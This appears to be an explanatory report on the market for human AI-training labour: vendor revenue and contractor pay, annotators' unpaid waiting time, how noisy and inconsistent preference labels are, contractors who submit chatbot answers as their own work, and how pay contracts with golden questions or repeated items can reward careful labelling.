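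The clearest figures on where the money goes come from Mercor. Zhidongxi's *The AI “data factory” behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an article in Chinese, summarises a July 2026 report by The Information on one of the company's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. The half-year total was about 70% more than Mercor took in during all of 2025, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra estimates that by the end of October customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year.

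Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If a developer pays $150 for an hour of a lawyer's time, the lawyer gets roughly $100. Two-thirds of Mercor's $614 million in revenue over six months is about $2.3 million a day. This fits a May article by two of its engineers, *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), which said the company was paying out over $2 million a day. The engineers also admitted that project leads recorded some finished tasks in a spreadsheet and issued the bonuses by hand, so a contractor could lose a bonus because someone forgot it or mistyped the amount.

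Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030. At 56%, no more than $66 of that $150 could go to the lawyer. But Mercor also plans to sell more simulated software in which AI agents can practise, and this may need fewer paid hours per dollar of revenue, so the forecast is weak evidence that the company means to cut pay.

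Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November. The announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), says that more than five million experts in the company's network are getting paid to train AI. Few of them can be earning much, because in May Mercor had a little over 30,000 active contractors in a week, or 0.6% of five million. The rest of the network is mostly a reserve of people it could call on. Scale AI also has a large reserve, and told Dzieza that it had more than 700,000 people with degrees.

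### What the listings offer

The rate of $400 an hour made headlines in October, after Bloomberg reported it. OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026) offers $140 to $400 to people with an active US bar licence. LinkedIn's *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026), Mercor's *Attorney at Law* and Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* list rates from other advertisers, all less than $400. The rates for physicists and software engineers below are Bloomberg's, from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The lowest rate is micro1's, from AITraining.jobs' *Data Annotator*.

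| Work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney with a US licence | $140 to $400 |
| Senior US attorney, LinkedIn | $150 to $200 |
| Senior attorney or legal academic, Mercor | $110 to $140 |
| Lawyers in general, Mercor | $55 to $150 or more |
| Condensed matter physicist | up to $170 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 |
| General annotator, most countries | $6 to $10 |

In November 2025, Surge AI was offering start-up chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

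Pay for the same kind of work can vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' median advertised rates for roles open to US residents. In early December 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The widest gap was in law, medicine and finance, where the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. That category is broad enough to include both surgeons and bookkeepers, so some of the gap must come from differences in the jobs.

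### What annotators receive

Mercor's average pay was $110 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). That rate would come to nearly $230,000 a year at 40 hours a week, but the typical Mercor contractor works far fewer hours.

By its own figures, Mercor had just over 30,000 experts in late 2025 and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of over $85 an hour, according to *Mercor founders*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. That is about $350 a week each, or four hours' work. By May 2026 the average payout was about $470 a week, which would come to around $24,000 over a year. By August Mercor was paying out more than $4 million a day. If the number of active contractors had not changed, they were averaging about $930 a week, or eight and a half hours at $110. A minority of people working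 long hours could be raising these averages, in which case most contractors would be getting less.

A San Francisco pediatrician spends ten hours a week training AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Mercor's listing for a senior attorney offers about five hours a week for four to six weeks, for a total of $2,200 to $4,200. That is good extra income for a lawyer with a practice, but a poor substitute for a salary. Annotators can earn more. One playwright told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month.

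The most useful evidence on ordinary raters' pay is a survey in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America. The union's branch for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The median respondent earned $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which the union multiplies over 52 weeks to get $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

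Much of their time was unpaid. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

The survey is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are. It covers 160 people in one country, and those with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's questions. Raters who work on Google products may also be over-represented. The annual figure assumes 52 paid weeks and multiplies two medians that may come from different people, so the median worker's real income could be higher or lower. But the hours spent waiting match what workers at other companies told Dzieza, and they greatly affect what a job pays.

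### Effective hourly pay

Effective hourly pay is total pay divided by all the hours a person spends, including unpaid training, waiting and rejected work. Suppose an annotator earns $20 an hour for 25 paid hours and spends another 10 hours unpaid:

$20 × 25 / (25 + 10) = $14.29

The advertised rate would have to be $28 for this person to earn $20 for every hour spent.

At the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours, three unpaid hours of waiting reduce effective pay to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76. Whether all of that waiting should count is debatable, because someone who can cook dinner until a task appears loses less than someone who has to watch the screen. Waiting is hard to combine with anything else when workers have to compete for tasks as they arrive. Katya, one of Dzieza's interviewees, said her colleagues "jump on them like piranhas", and she ended up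 answering alerts at dinner.

Short projects also lower the effective hourly rate, because the unpaid hours at the start are spread over less work. A lawyer who spends five unpaid hours on the interview, contract and instructions for a 20-hour job at $140 an hour effectively earns $112 an hour, compared with nearly $137 if the job lasts 200 hours.

Vendors can also cut effective pay without changing the hourly rate, by allowing less time for each task. Dzieza spoke to a retail expert whose target for one kind of task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. A person on $40 an hour who still needed eight hours, but recorded only the three and a half allowed, would make $17.50 an hour. Some contractors did stop recording their time and keep working because they were afraid of losing the job.

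### What pushes rates up and down

Scarce expertise probably explains the highest rates. A lawyer with a US licence can already earn a lot elsewhere, so a vendor has to offer enough to compete. The supply is also small. DataAnnotation, Surge AI's work platform, advertises just over 400 active legal contributors, and it recruits law students as well as practising lawyers. We can safely infer that scarcity raises pay, but the listings show only that lawyers get more than general annotators, not how much of the premium comes from scarcity and how much from harder tasks.

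General annotators compete with people all over the world. Shoba Kirubakaran, the Indian factory worker, earns $90 a month packing aprons. She would make that in 15 hours at $6 an hour, the bottom of micro1's range. A US company could not legally pay an employee $6 an hour, but it could generally offer a contractor that rate.

A pay cut at Mercor in November 2025 shows how little bargaining power general annotators have. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project and invited them to a new one. Dzieza's interviewees found that it was the same job at $16 an hour. Thousands joined, even though the new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Mercor said the change would bring "greater earning stability and consistent access to work", according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash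 over alleged pay cuts*. The 24% cut is well documented, but nobody has published how many people refused it or whether the quality of the tags fell, so it is unclear how much further Mercor could have cut pay.

The small number of buyers probably holds rates down too. Dzieza's industry sources counted about half a dozen AI companies that buy this data in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A vendor that loses one of these customers loses a large part of its income. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. If a developer changes its instructions and tasks start to take longer after the vendor has quoted a price, the vendor cuts pay or asks people to work faster. Annotators also sign confidentiality agreements that stop them from telling the next vendor what they have done, which makes it harder to use their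 experience to ask for higher pay.

How much this lowers pay is unknown. Vendors compete for workers as well as contracts, and Mercor initially attracted people by paying more than its rivals. Its margin may be rising because it now feels less need to pay more than they do, but the rise could equally come from selling different products.

Annotators don't reliably get a higher rate for work that may end suddenly, though people in most trades expect one. Katya lost her first Mercor project within days of starting, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat. Because a vendor doesn't pay contractors while they wait for work, it can recruit more people than it needs and have them ready for the next order. This gives the developer a flexible workforce at the contractors' expense. Interviews and the union's survey both document the waiting, but neither shows what rate annotators would have demanded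 for steadier work.

### AI feedback as a cheaper substitute

AI feedback is the most direct limit on the price of simple ratings. At Lambert's prices, a human preference label costs at least a hundred times as much as an AI one. At current list prices, GPT-6.2 Sol can read a prompt and two 500-token answers for about a quarter of a cent, and a thousand tokens of reasoning would add one cent. A person paid $15 an hour who takes three minutes costs 75 cents, before the vendor adds its share. A developer will pay the difference only where it thinks human judgement is better or provides information a model can't.

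For many judgements, developers now want experts to set the standard and AI to apply it. Suppose an expert earning $110 an hour spends three hours writing a rubric, for a total of $330. If a model uses the rubric to grade a thousand answers, the expert's work costs 33 cents an answer. Developers can therefore afford high hourly rates for experts, and they need far fewer hours from people who only rate answers.

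Demand has shifted toward experts. PYMNTS reports that they make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform known for recruiting people for surveys and studies. Yupp's founders blamed the same shift for its closure. Mercor's average rate rose from over $85 an hour in late 2025 to $110 a year later, though the company may have hired more expensive specialists rather than raised anyone's pay. So far, cheap AI feedback has not reduced Mercor's total spending on human work. Its daily payouts more than doubled between late 2025 and August 2026.

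Experts can become replaceable too, sometimes within a single project. Developers often want rubrics only for requests their models still fail. A linguist who had written three or four rubrics a week for a year told Dzieza that by late 2025 he was lucky to finish one a week, because the models could answer questions about even obscure theories and Indigenous languages. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when they spoke.

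Simulated software may replace some of the remaining human feedback. An AI agent can practise booking a shipment or closing a company's accounts in a copy of the program, and an automatic test can check whether it succeeded. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications. Someone still has to decide what counts as properly closed accounts, so accountants may find work designing the tests even as developers need fewer of them to grade the results.

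## How reliable are paid labels, and does higher pay improve them?

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, two annotators comparing the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. Later measurements vary widely, but none of the preference datasets below comes close to full agreement. How much higher pay could reduce the disagreement depends on why annotators disagree.

### Four reasons why two labels differ

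Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. One answer is short and correct, while the other is warmer and more detailed but gives too high a limit. An annotator who prefers the detailed answer may have clicked on it without reading, or may have read both answers carefully without knowing the correct limit. They may have been told to choose the more "helpful" answer and taken that to mean the friendlier one. Or they may have noticed the mistake and still thought the fuller explanation was better overall.

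Carelessness, lack of knowledge, unclear instructions and a real difference of taste can all produce the same label, but they need different remedies. Closer checking or a bonus might reduce carelessness. Lack of knowledge calls for a different annotator, and unclear instructions need rewriting. A real difference of taste is not an error, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should record and analyse such differences. The causes can also interact. In the taxonomy of *Beyond Consensus* (2026), for example, people from different groups can read an ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

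In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree. They read samples of disagreements from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. A disagreement could have several causes. The most common was the length of the answers, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Vague prompts contributed to about a fifth. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. The researchers concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

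This is good evidence that most disagreements have a sensible explanation, but weaker evidence that the annotators actually had those reasons, because the researchers inferred them afterwards from a small sample. An annotator who picked the longer answer at random would look just like one who enjoys detail.

### Why agreement doesn't measure quality

A simple calculation shows how little an agreement rate reveals about its causes. Suppose annotators flip a coin on some items, as in Liu and colleagues' *How Humans Help LLMs*, but always agree when they are careful. If each annotator is careful on a share c of the items, two of them agree on this share:

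(1 + c²) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% implies that c is 0.68, so each annotator is guessing on about a third of the items. Now suppose instead that everyone is careful but tastes differ, with a share p of people preferring one answer in each pair. The agreement rate is now:

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement would also be 73% if 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% preferred the other. A payment scheme that ended guessing would raise agreement to 100% if guessing caused all the disagreement, but would have no effect if the cause were differences in taste.

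Annotators can also agree because they share the same ignorance or preferences. If none of them know the right dose of paracetamol and they all like detailed answers, they will all prefer a detailed answer with a dangerous dose to a brief one with the correct dose.

Asking the same person twice reveals inconsistency that differences of taste between people can't explain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 59% where they had first called an answer only slightly better, and 74% for the rest. Someone with a steady preference who records it correctly 80% of the time would give the same answer twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes and the same accuracy would agree equally often. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a good deal of the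 disagreement between annotators would remain even if they all wanted the same thing.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found large inconsistencies within individual annotators' ratings in two datasets that used a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed mainly in wording. The researchers argue that people often have no opinion on such items until someone asks, and then make one up.

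The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But an annotator can be perfectly consistent and still judge badly, for example by giving every prompt 100. Repeating a question also doesn't show that one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

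Published agreement rates are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites a rate of 81% for people comparing answers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations from 2023. *SocialArena* (2026) gave each item to three annotators, who chose among four labels.

| Data | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Two annotators agree | About 73% |
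| MT-Bench | Two people agree | 81% |
| MultiPref | Four annotators split over the better answer | 39% of pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators split over the better answer | 24% of pairs |
| *SocialArena* | All three annotators give the same label | 39% of items |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | One person chooses the same side after three days | 68% of comparisons |

*SocialArena*'s 39% can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's 73%, because the agreement expected by chance depends on the number of annotators and labels. Three people choosing at random among four labels would all agree only 6% of the time. *SocialArena*'s results imply that any two of its annotators agreed on about 57% of items, against 25% by chance. With only two labels, two people would agree 50% of the time by chance. Some researchers therefore report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for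 perfect agreement. Kappa is low for both MultiPref (0.27) and HelpSteer2 (0.39).

### What noisy labels do to a trained model

A noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong, so measuring it requires someone to decide which labels are right. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a noise rate of 19% to 37% for human labels on MT-Bench. The 19% is 100% minus the 81% agreement rate, so it counts every difference of taste as an error.

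Statistical estimates of label noise have a similar problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labelled by both people and AI, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and 48% in SHP, which Stanford researchers built from Reddit votes. The SHP figure can't be a rate of random mistakes. If 48% of the labels were random flips, no model could predict more than 52% of them, yet Gao and colleagues cite a reward model that predicted 74%. Many of the labels the method flagged must follow a pattern, perhaps reflecting what Reddit users like.

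Gao and colleagues tested how noise in preference labels affects a model by adding the noise themselves. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its preferences as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters generated pairs of answers, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of the preference labels before training the language model on them. They then measured how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for chatbot replies.

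Raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the share was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the share was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50%, where labels carry no information, it made the model worse.

Simple statistics suggest why the curve bends. Random errors at a rate ρ shrink the average difference between the votes for two answers by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. The number of labels needed to detect that difference therefore grows roughly in proportion to:

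1 / (1 − 2ρ)²

The case for spending more on label quality is strongest when the labels are very bad. A developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels at 20% noise as with perfect data, and 25 times as many at 40%. It could therefore pay up to nine times as much per label to cut noise from 40% to 20%. By the same formula, cutting noise from 20% to 10% would justify paying only about 1.8 times as much.

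These results apply to random errors. If most annotators favour long answers, correct or not, buying more labels reinforces that bias in the trained model. The experiment also used a small model by today's standards and took its ground truth from a reward model trained on noisy human labels.

Later work is broadly consistent with it. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Im and Li showed in 2025 that moderate noise doesn't necessarily prevent learning if the data is well structured. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers trained reward models on verified labels collected under clear guidelines, and the models improved on every benchmark the researchers tried. Clear instructions cost little compared with a pay rise for every annotator, but this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions and how much from verification.

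Developers can also filter out doubtful labels after paying for them. Gao and colleagues found that discarding examples on which a model had low confidence helped with some kinds of noise. But those may be the examples on which people really disagree. Keeping them doesn't ensure that a reward model reflects the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

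### Does more pay buy better work?

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, by Mason and Watts (2009). They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to put traffic-camera photographs in chronological order, and varied the pay from 1 to 10 cents per set. Workers on higher rates sorted more sets, but no more accurately. A likely reason, based on what workers said the task was worth, is that those who earned more also thought they deserved more, so they felt no better paid than the others.

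The method of payment mattered more than the amount. In a second experiment, on word-search puzzles, workers paid per completed puzzle did better work for less money than workers paid per word found.

Ho, Slivkins, Suri and Vaughan (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses for good performance. Workers who proofread a text for 50 cents found more errors when they could earn another dollar for doing it well. The exact standard required made little difference, but the bonus had to be large enough to notice. Bonuses did not improve the transcription of handwriting or audio, probably because a worker who can't make out a word won't do much better by trying harder. Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses raise quality only on tasks where extra effort does. They also found that workers on a flat rate expected to lose their pay if their work was bad enough, so even flat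 pay gave them some reason to be careful.

A bonus could well improve labels in the parts of preference labelling that resemble proofreading, because someone who checks the facts in two long answers will find more mistakes in ten minutes than in one. It is unlikely to help much when the labeller is choosing between two equally good poems.

The older experiments are a poor guide to some other features of today's market. Their tasks took minutes and had right answers, which made good work easy to reward. Many annotators now work by the hour for months and can lose the job if their ratings fall. Mason and Watts also varied the pay of people who had already signed up, so their experiment can't show whether a better rate attracts better workers. A vendor that offers lawyers $150 an hour when other annotators earn $15 is trying to recruit people with legal expertise rather than to get more effort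 from each worker.

Experiments on language-model data have not settled whether higher pay improves labels. Liu and colleagues ran a golden-question test on Prolific in which 90 people compared chatbot answers for the same base pay and a chance at the same bonus. The test helped identify careful annotators, but it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because no group was offered different pay.

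### Are experts more reliable?

Early research suggested that buyers could often do without experts. Snow and colleagues showed in 2008 that the combined judgements of several non-experts could match an expert's on language tasks. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues credit this result with making crowdsourcing popular in their field. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

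Two early projects compared preference labels from hired annotators with the judgements of AI researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reported that OpenAI's annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time on the data behind HH-RLHF. OpenAI trained its annotators closely and gave them detailed feedback, while Anthropic largely left its crowd workers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The tasks also differed, so training may explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's result suggests that a well-trained generalist can judge a summary about as reliably as a researcher.

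A developer can't get good labels on specialist subjects such as advanced chemistry by offering general annotators a bonus. GPQA (Rein and colleagues, 2023) is a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields managed 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. The researchers designed the questions to defeat outsiders, so the gap is larger than it would be on everyday requests.

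Even on ordinary language tasks, vetting can matter more than the advertised price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. The researchers paid 41 crowd workers but had to discard the work of 23, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students. In a small pilot, the students got 80.8% right, against 68.5% for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English, but the difference could have been due to chance.

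### Annotators who use chatbots

Some annotators paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. The developer then pays the human rate for an AI judgement and wrongly believes that a human made it.

Agreement rates can hide annotators' use of chatbots. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that an AI judge gave the same verdict 86% of the time when it repeated a comparison. Two annotators who consult that chatbot will probably agree more often than InstructGPT's annotators did. Any mistakes will be the chatbot's, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't average them out.

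The first widely cited estimate of how many crowd workers use language models came from a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI writing, they estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a text summarising task had used one. Summarising is easy to delegate to a language model, so this is not a good estimate for all crowd work.

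In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) asked people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk for their views on drones and privacy. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both groups earned $1.25 for five minutes, or $15 an hour, so the rate of pay can't explain the difference. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or running several accounts.

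Suspected AI answers also differed in substance. When the survey asked how drone operators should handle people's data, 11% of participants suspected of using AI wanted it deleted, compared with 30% of the other participants. When asked to name anyone they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants.

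Stopping careless workers from using AI doesn't make them do the job well. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

The largest study gives a much lower figure. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with nearly 713,000 of their submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it for a study at least once, but ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of submissions. Of those submissions, 64% came from 21 people. The share of submissions made with ChatGPT's help did not rise detectably over the period, even though the models improved greatly.

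That is reassuring about Prolific, but less so about preference labelling. The researchers couldn't see whether people used Claude, Gemini or other chatbots, and people who agree to share their chat histories may be less likely to have used AI for the tasks. AI use was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and preference labelling can take a long time when the answers being compared are detailed. More than half of the assisted submissions used AI for a subjective answer, such as an opinion or a preference, which developers want to come from a person.

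Commercial projects have had the same trouble. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by Inc magazine, reported that Scale AI contractors submitted large amounts of spam to a programme for training Google's models between March 2023 and April 2024, including reasoning written by GPT. Many were still paid, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work.

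Buyers often can't tell whether a paid answer was written by AI. Of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced written answers, 44 told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-written ones, and the most experienced were more likely to have noticed them. Many of those 44 looked for suspiciously fast work. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users typically took longer than everyone else (ten minutes compared with six), although the difference was not statistically significant.

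In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers paid for 99.6% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT, including all 60 where the instructions clearly forbade AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay. When researchers pay for nearly all such work, a higher rate rewards people who paste the task into a chatbot as much as people who read it.

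## How can pay reward careful work when there is no right answer?

An employer can pay a proofreader for each mistake found, but a preference label looks the same whether the annotator read both answers or neither. To reward careful labelling, a developer has to tie pay to something observable that careful annotators do more often than careless ones. It can check labels against an expert's, repeat questions, plant questions with known answers or compare annotators with one another, though annotators can find ways round all of these checks.

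### A contract for effort the company can't see

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model an annotator who reads a share η (eta) of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company wants η to be high but can't observe it. This creates moral hazard, where a paid person can put in less effort because the payer can't see it. The company can only check a sample of n items and base the pay, w, on how many pass.

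Care costs the annotator effort, E(η), and the last few percentage points cost the most. Pay brings her a benefit, G(w), which rises more slowly as w grows, so losing $50 hurts her more than an extra $50 helps. A contract has to meet two conditions. The participation condition is that taking the job leaves her at least as well off as turning it down, which is worth U₀ to her:

average G(w) − E(η) ≥ U₀

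The incentive condition is that the η the company wants is also the best choice for her:

η maximises average G(w) − E(η)

Suppose that labelling a week's batch costs an annotator the equivalent of 50η² dollars in effort and that turning the job down is worth $300 to her. Suppose also, for simplicity, that she cares only about her average pay. A flat wage of $345 would persuade her to take the job, but she would then do best to guess every label. The company could instead pay $149.30 plus $211.10 multiplied by the share of checked items that pass. If 92.75% pass when η is 0.95, 86% when it is 0.8 and 50% when she guesses everything, she has these options:

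| Share read carefully (η) | Average pay | Cost of effort | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $255 | $0 | $255 |
| 0.8 | $331 | $32 | $299 |
| 0.95 | $345 | $45 | $300 |

The contract barely meets both conditions. If the company paid 10% less for passed items, she would do best to lower η to about 0.86.

### Three ways to check an annotator

The most familiar check is expert review, in which an expert labels some of the same items. The chance that the expert and the annotator agree is:

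(1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how clearly the expert and careful annotators share a preference. If they would always choose the same answer, c is 1. If they favour the same answer but each would choose it only 77% of the time, c is about 0.3. If careful people split evenly over a pair, c is 0, and comparing an annotator's label with the expert's can't show whether the annotator read the pair.

A self-consistency check gives the annotator the same item twice. The chance that her two labels match is:

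1/2 + η(1 − δ) / 2

δ (delta) allows for honest changes of mind. At δ = 0.1, an annotator who reads everything carefully still contradicts herself on 5% of repeated items. This check requires an extra label but no expert, and differences of taste between people don't affect it.

A golden question has an answer that almost every careful person would give, so it works like expert review with c close to 1. The table shows how well each check separates an annotator with η = 0.95 from one with η = 0.8.

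| Check | Pass rate at η = 0.95 | Pass rate at η = 0.8 | Items needed to match 100 repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, δ = 0.1 | 92.75% | 86% | 100 |
| Expert review, c = 0.3 | 64.25% | 62% | about 1,760 |
| Golden questions, c = 1 | 97.5% | 90% | about 60 |

The last column depends on how much one checked item reveals about η. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for these checks is:

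c² / (1 − c²η²)

For self-consistency, 1 − δ replaces c. The table uses η = 0.8. At η = 0.95, it would take about 3,070 expert-reviewed items to match 100 repeated ones.

With 100 repeated items and a pass mark of 90, the more careful annotator would pass 89% of the time and the less careful one 16%. With 100 expert-reviewed items and a pass mark of 64, they would pass about 56% and 38% of the time, which is too close to decide anyone's pay fairly. Liu and colleagues use the example of an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, and at that rate checking 1,760 items is hardly practical. They point out that a company that could afford to review hundreds of labels per annotator could hire the experts to do the labelling.

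However, the case for self-consistency depends heavily on δ. In the small experiment in the previous section, people chose the same side only 68% of the time after three days. Even if they had read everything carefully, δ would be 0.64, and 100 repeated items would be worth only about 150 expert-reviewed ones. Repeating the items sooner would raise the match rate, but partly because people would remember their earlier choices. A company should therefore measure δ on people it knows to be careful before it docks anyone's pay for inconsistency.

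Golden questions look best in the table, but using them requires finding suitable pairs. In their follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues pick the pairs a reward model is most confident about, meaning those with a predicted probability furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, a reward model's predictions matched the recorded labels for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

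They tested the method on the 90 Prolific annotators mentioned earlier. Each annotator chose the safer of two chatbot answers nine times, and two of the nine pairs were tests. For half the annotators, the tests were golden questions that looked like ordinary ones. The other half got the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Anyone who answered both tests correctly received a bonus worth half the base pay.

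| Type of test item | Accuracy on the other seven items, passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven items, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The golden questions separated the two groups better, by 11 percentage points compared with 7, but the difference is small for an experiment with 45 people in each half. The other seven items also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment shows little about close calls. An annotator could spot an obviously harmful reply and still guess whenever a choice required thought.

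Two test items are also too few to decide a bonus. Someone who answers by flipping a coin passes both a quarter of the time, but passes ten out of ten only about once in a thousand attempts. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of test items, or up to a hundred.

### Pass-or-fail bonuses and proportional pay

Suppose the company pays a $100 bonus to anyone who passes at least 90 of 100 repeated items. An annotator with η = 0.95 would miss the bonus about once in nine batches through bad luck and honest changes of mind. If she dislikes risk, the company has to offer more money for her to take the job. Liu and colleagues compare what the company gets from such a contract with what it would get in the ideal case, where it can see η and pay for it directly.

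The shortfall from the ideal shrinks as the company checks more items, but how fast depends on the type of contract. With linear pay, which rises in proportion to the pass rate, it shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of items checked. This is because the annotator's pay depends on an average of n results. The variance of that average falls as 1/n, and so does the extra money she needs for bearing the risk. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract in their model can improve on this rate.

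With a pass-or-fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items checked. The bonus gives an annotator a reason to take more care only while the result is in doubt. Checking more items makes the test more accurate, so someone comfortably above the pass mark is almost certain to get the bonus. She can then ease off until the risk of failing outweighs the effort she would save. More checking therefore brings her closer to the pass mark, and she still has a noticeable chance of falling just short. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 10,000 cuts the shortfall to 1% of its original size with linear pay, but only to about 7% with a bonus.

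This is much slower than you would expect from ordinary statistics. If η were fixed, like the defect rate of a machine, the chance of failing someone well above the pass mark would fall exponentially with the number of checks. Frick, Iijima and Ishii found in 2023 that bonuses improve at this fast rate when workers can choose only among a few separate levels of effort. But an annotator can choose any level, including one slightly lower than the company wants, and small differences take many checks to detect.

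These rates describe what happens as n grows, so they don't prove that linear pay is better for a company that checks 30 items. A bonus is also easy to explain and keeps effort near a standard the company chooses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the golden-question paper that linear pay gives less definite control. If annotators didn't mind risk, linear pay would reach the ideal with a single checked item, provided the company could make the pay vary enough.

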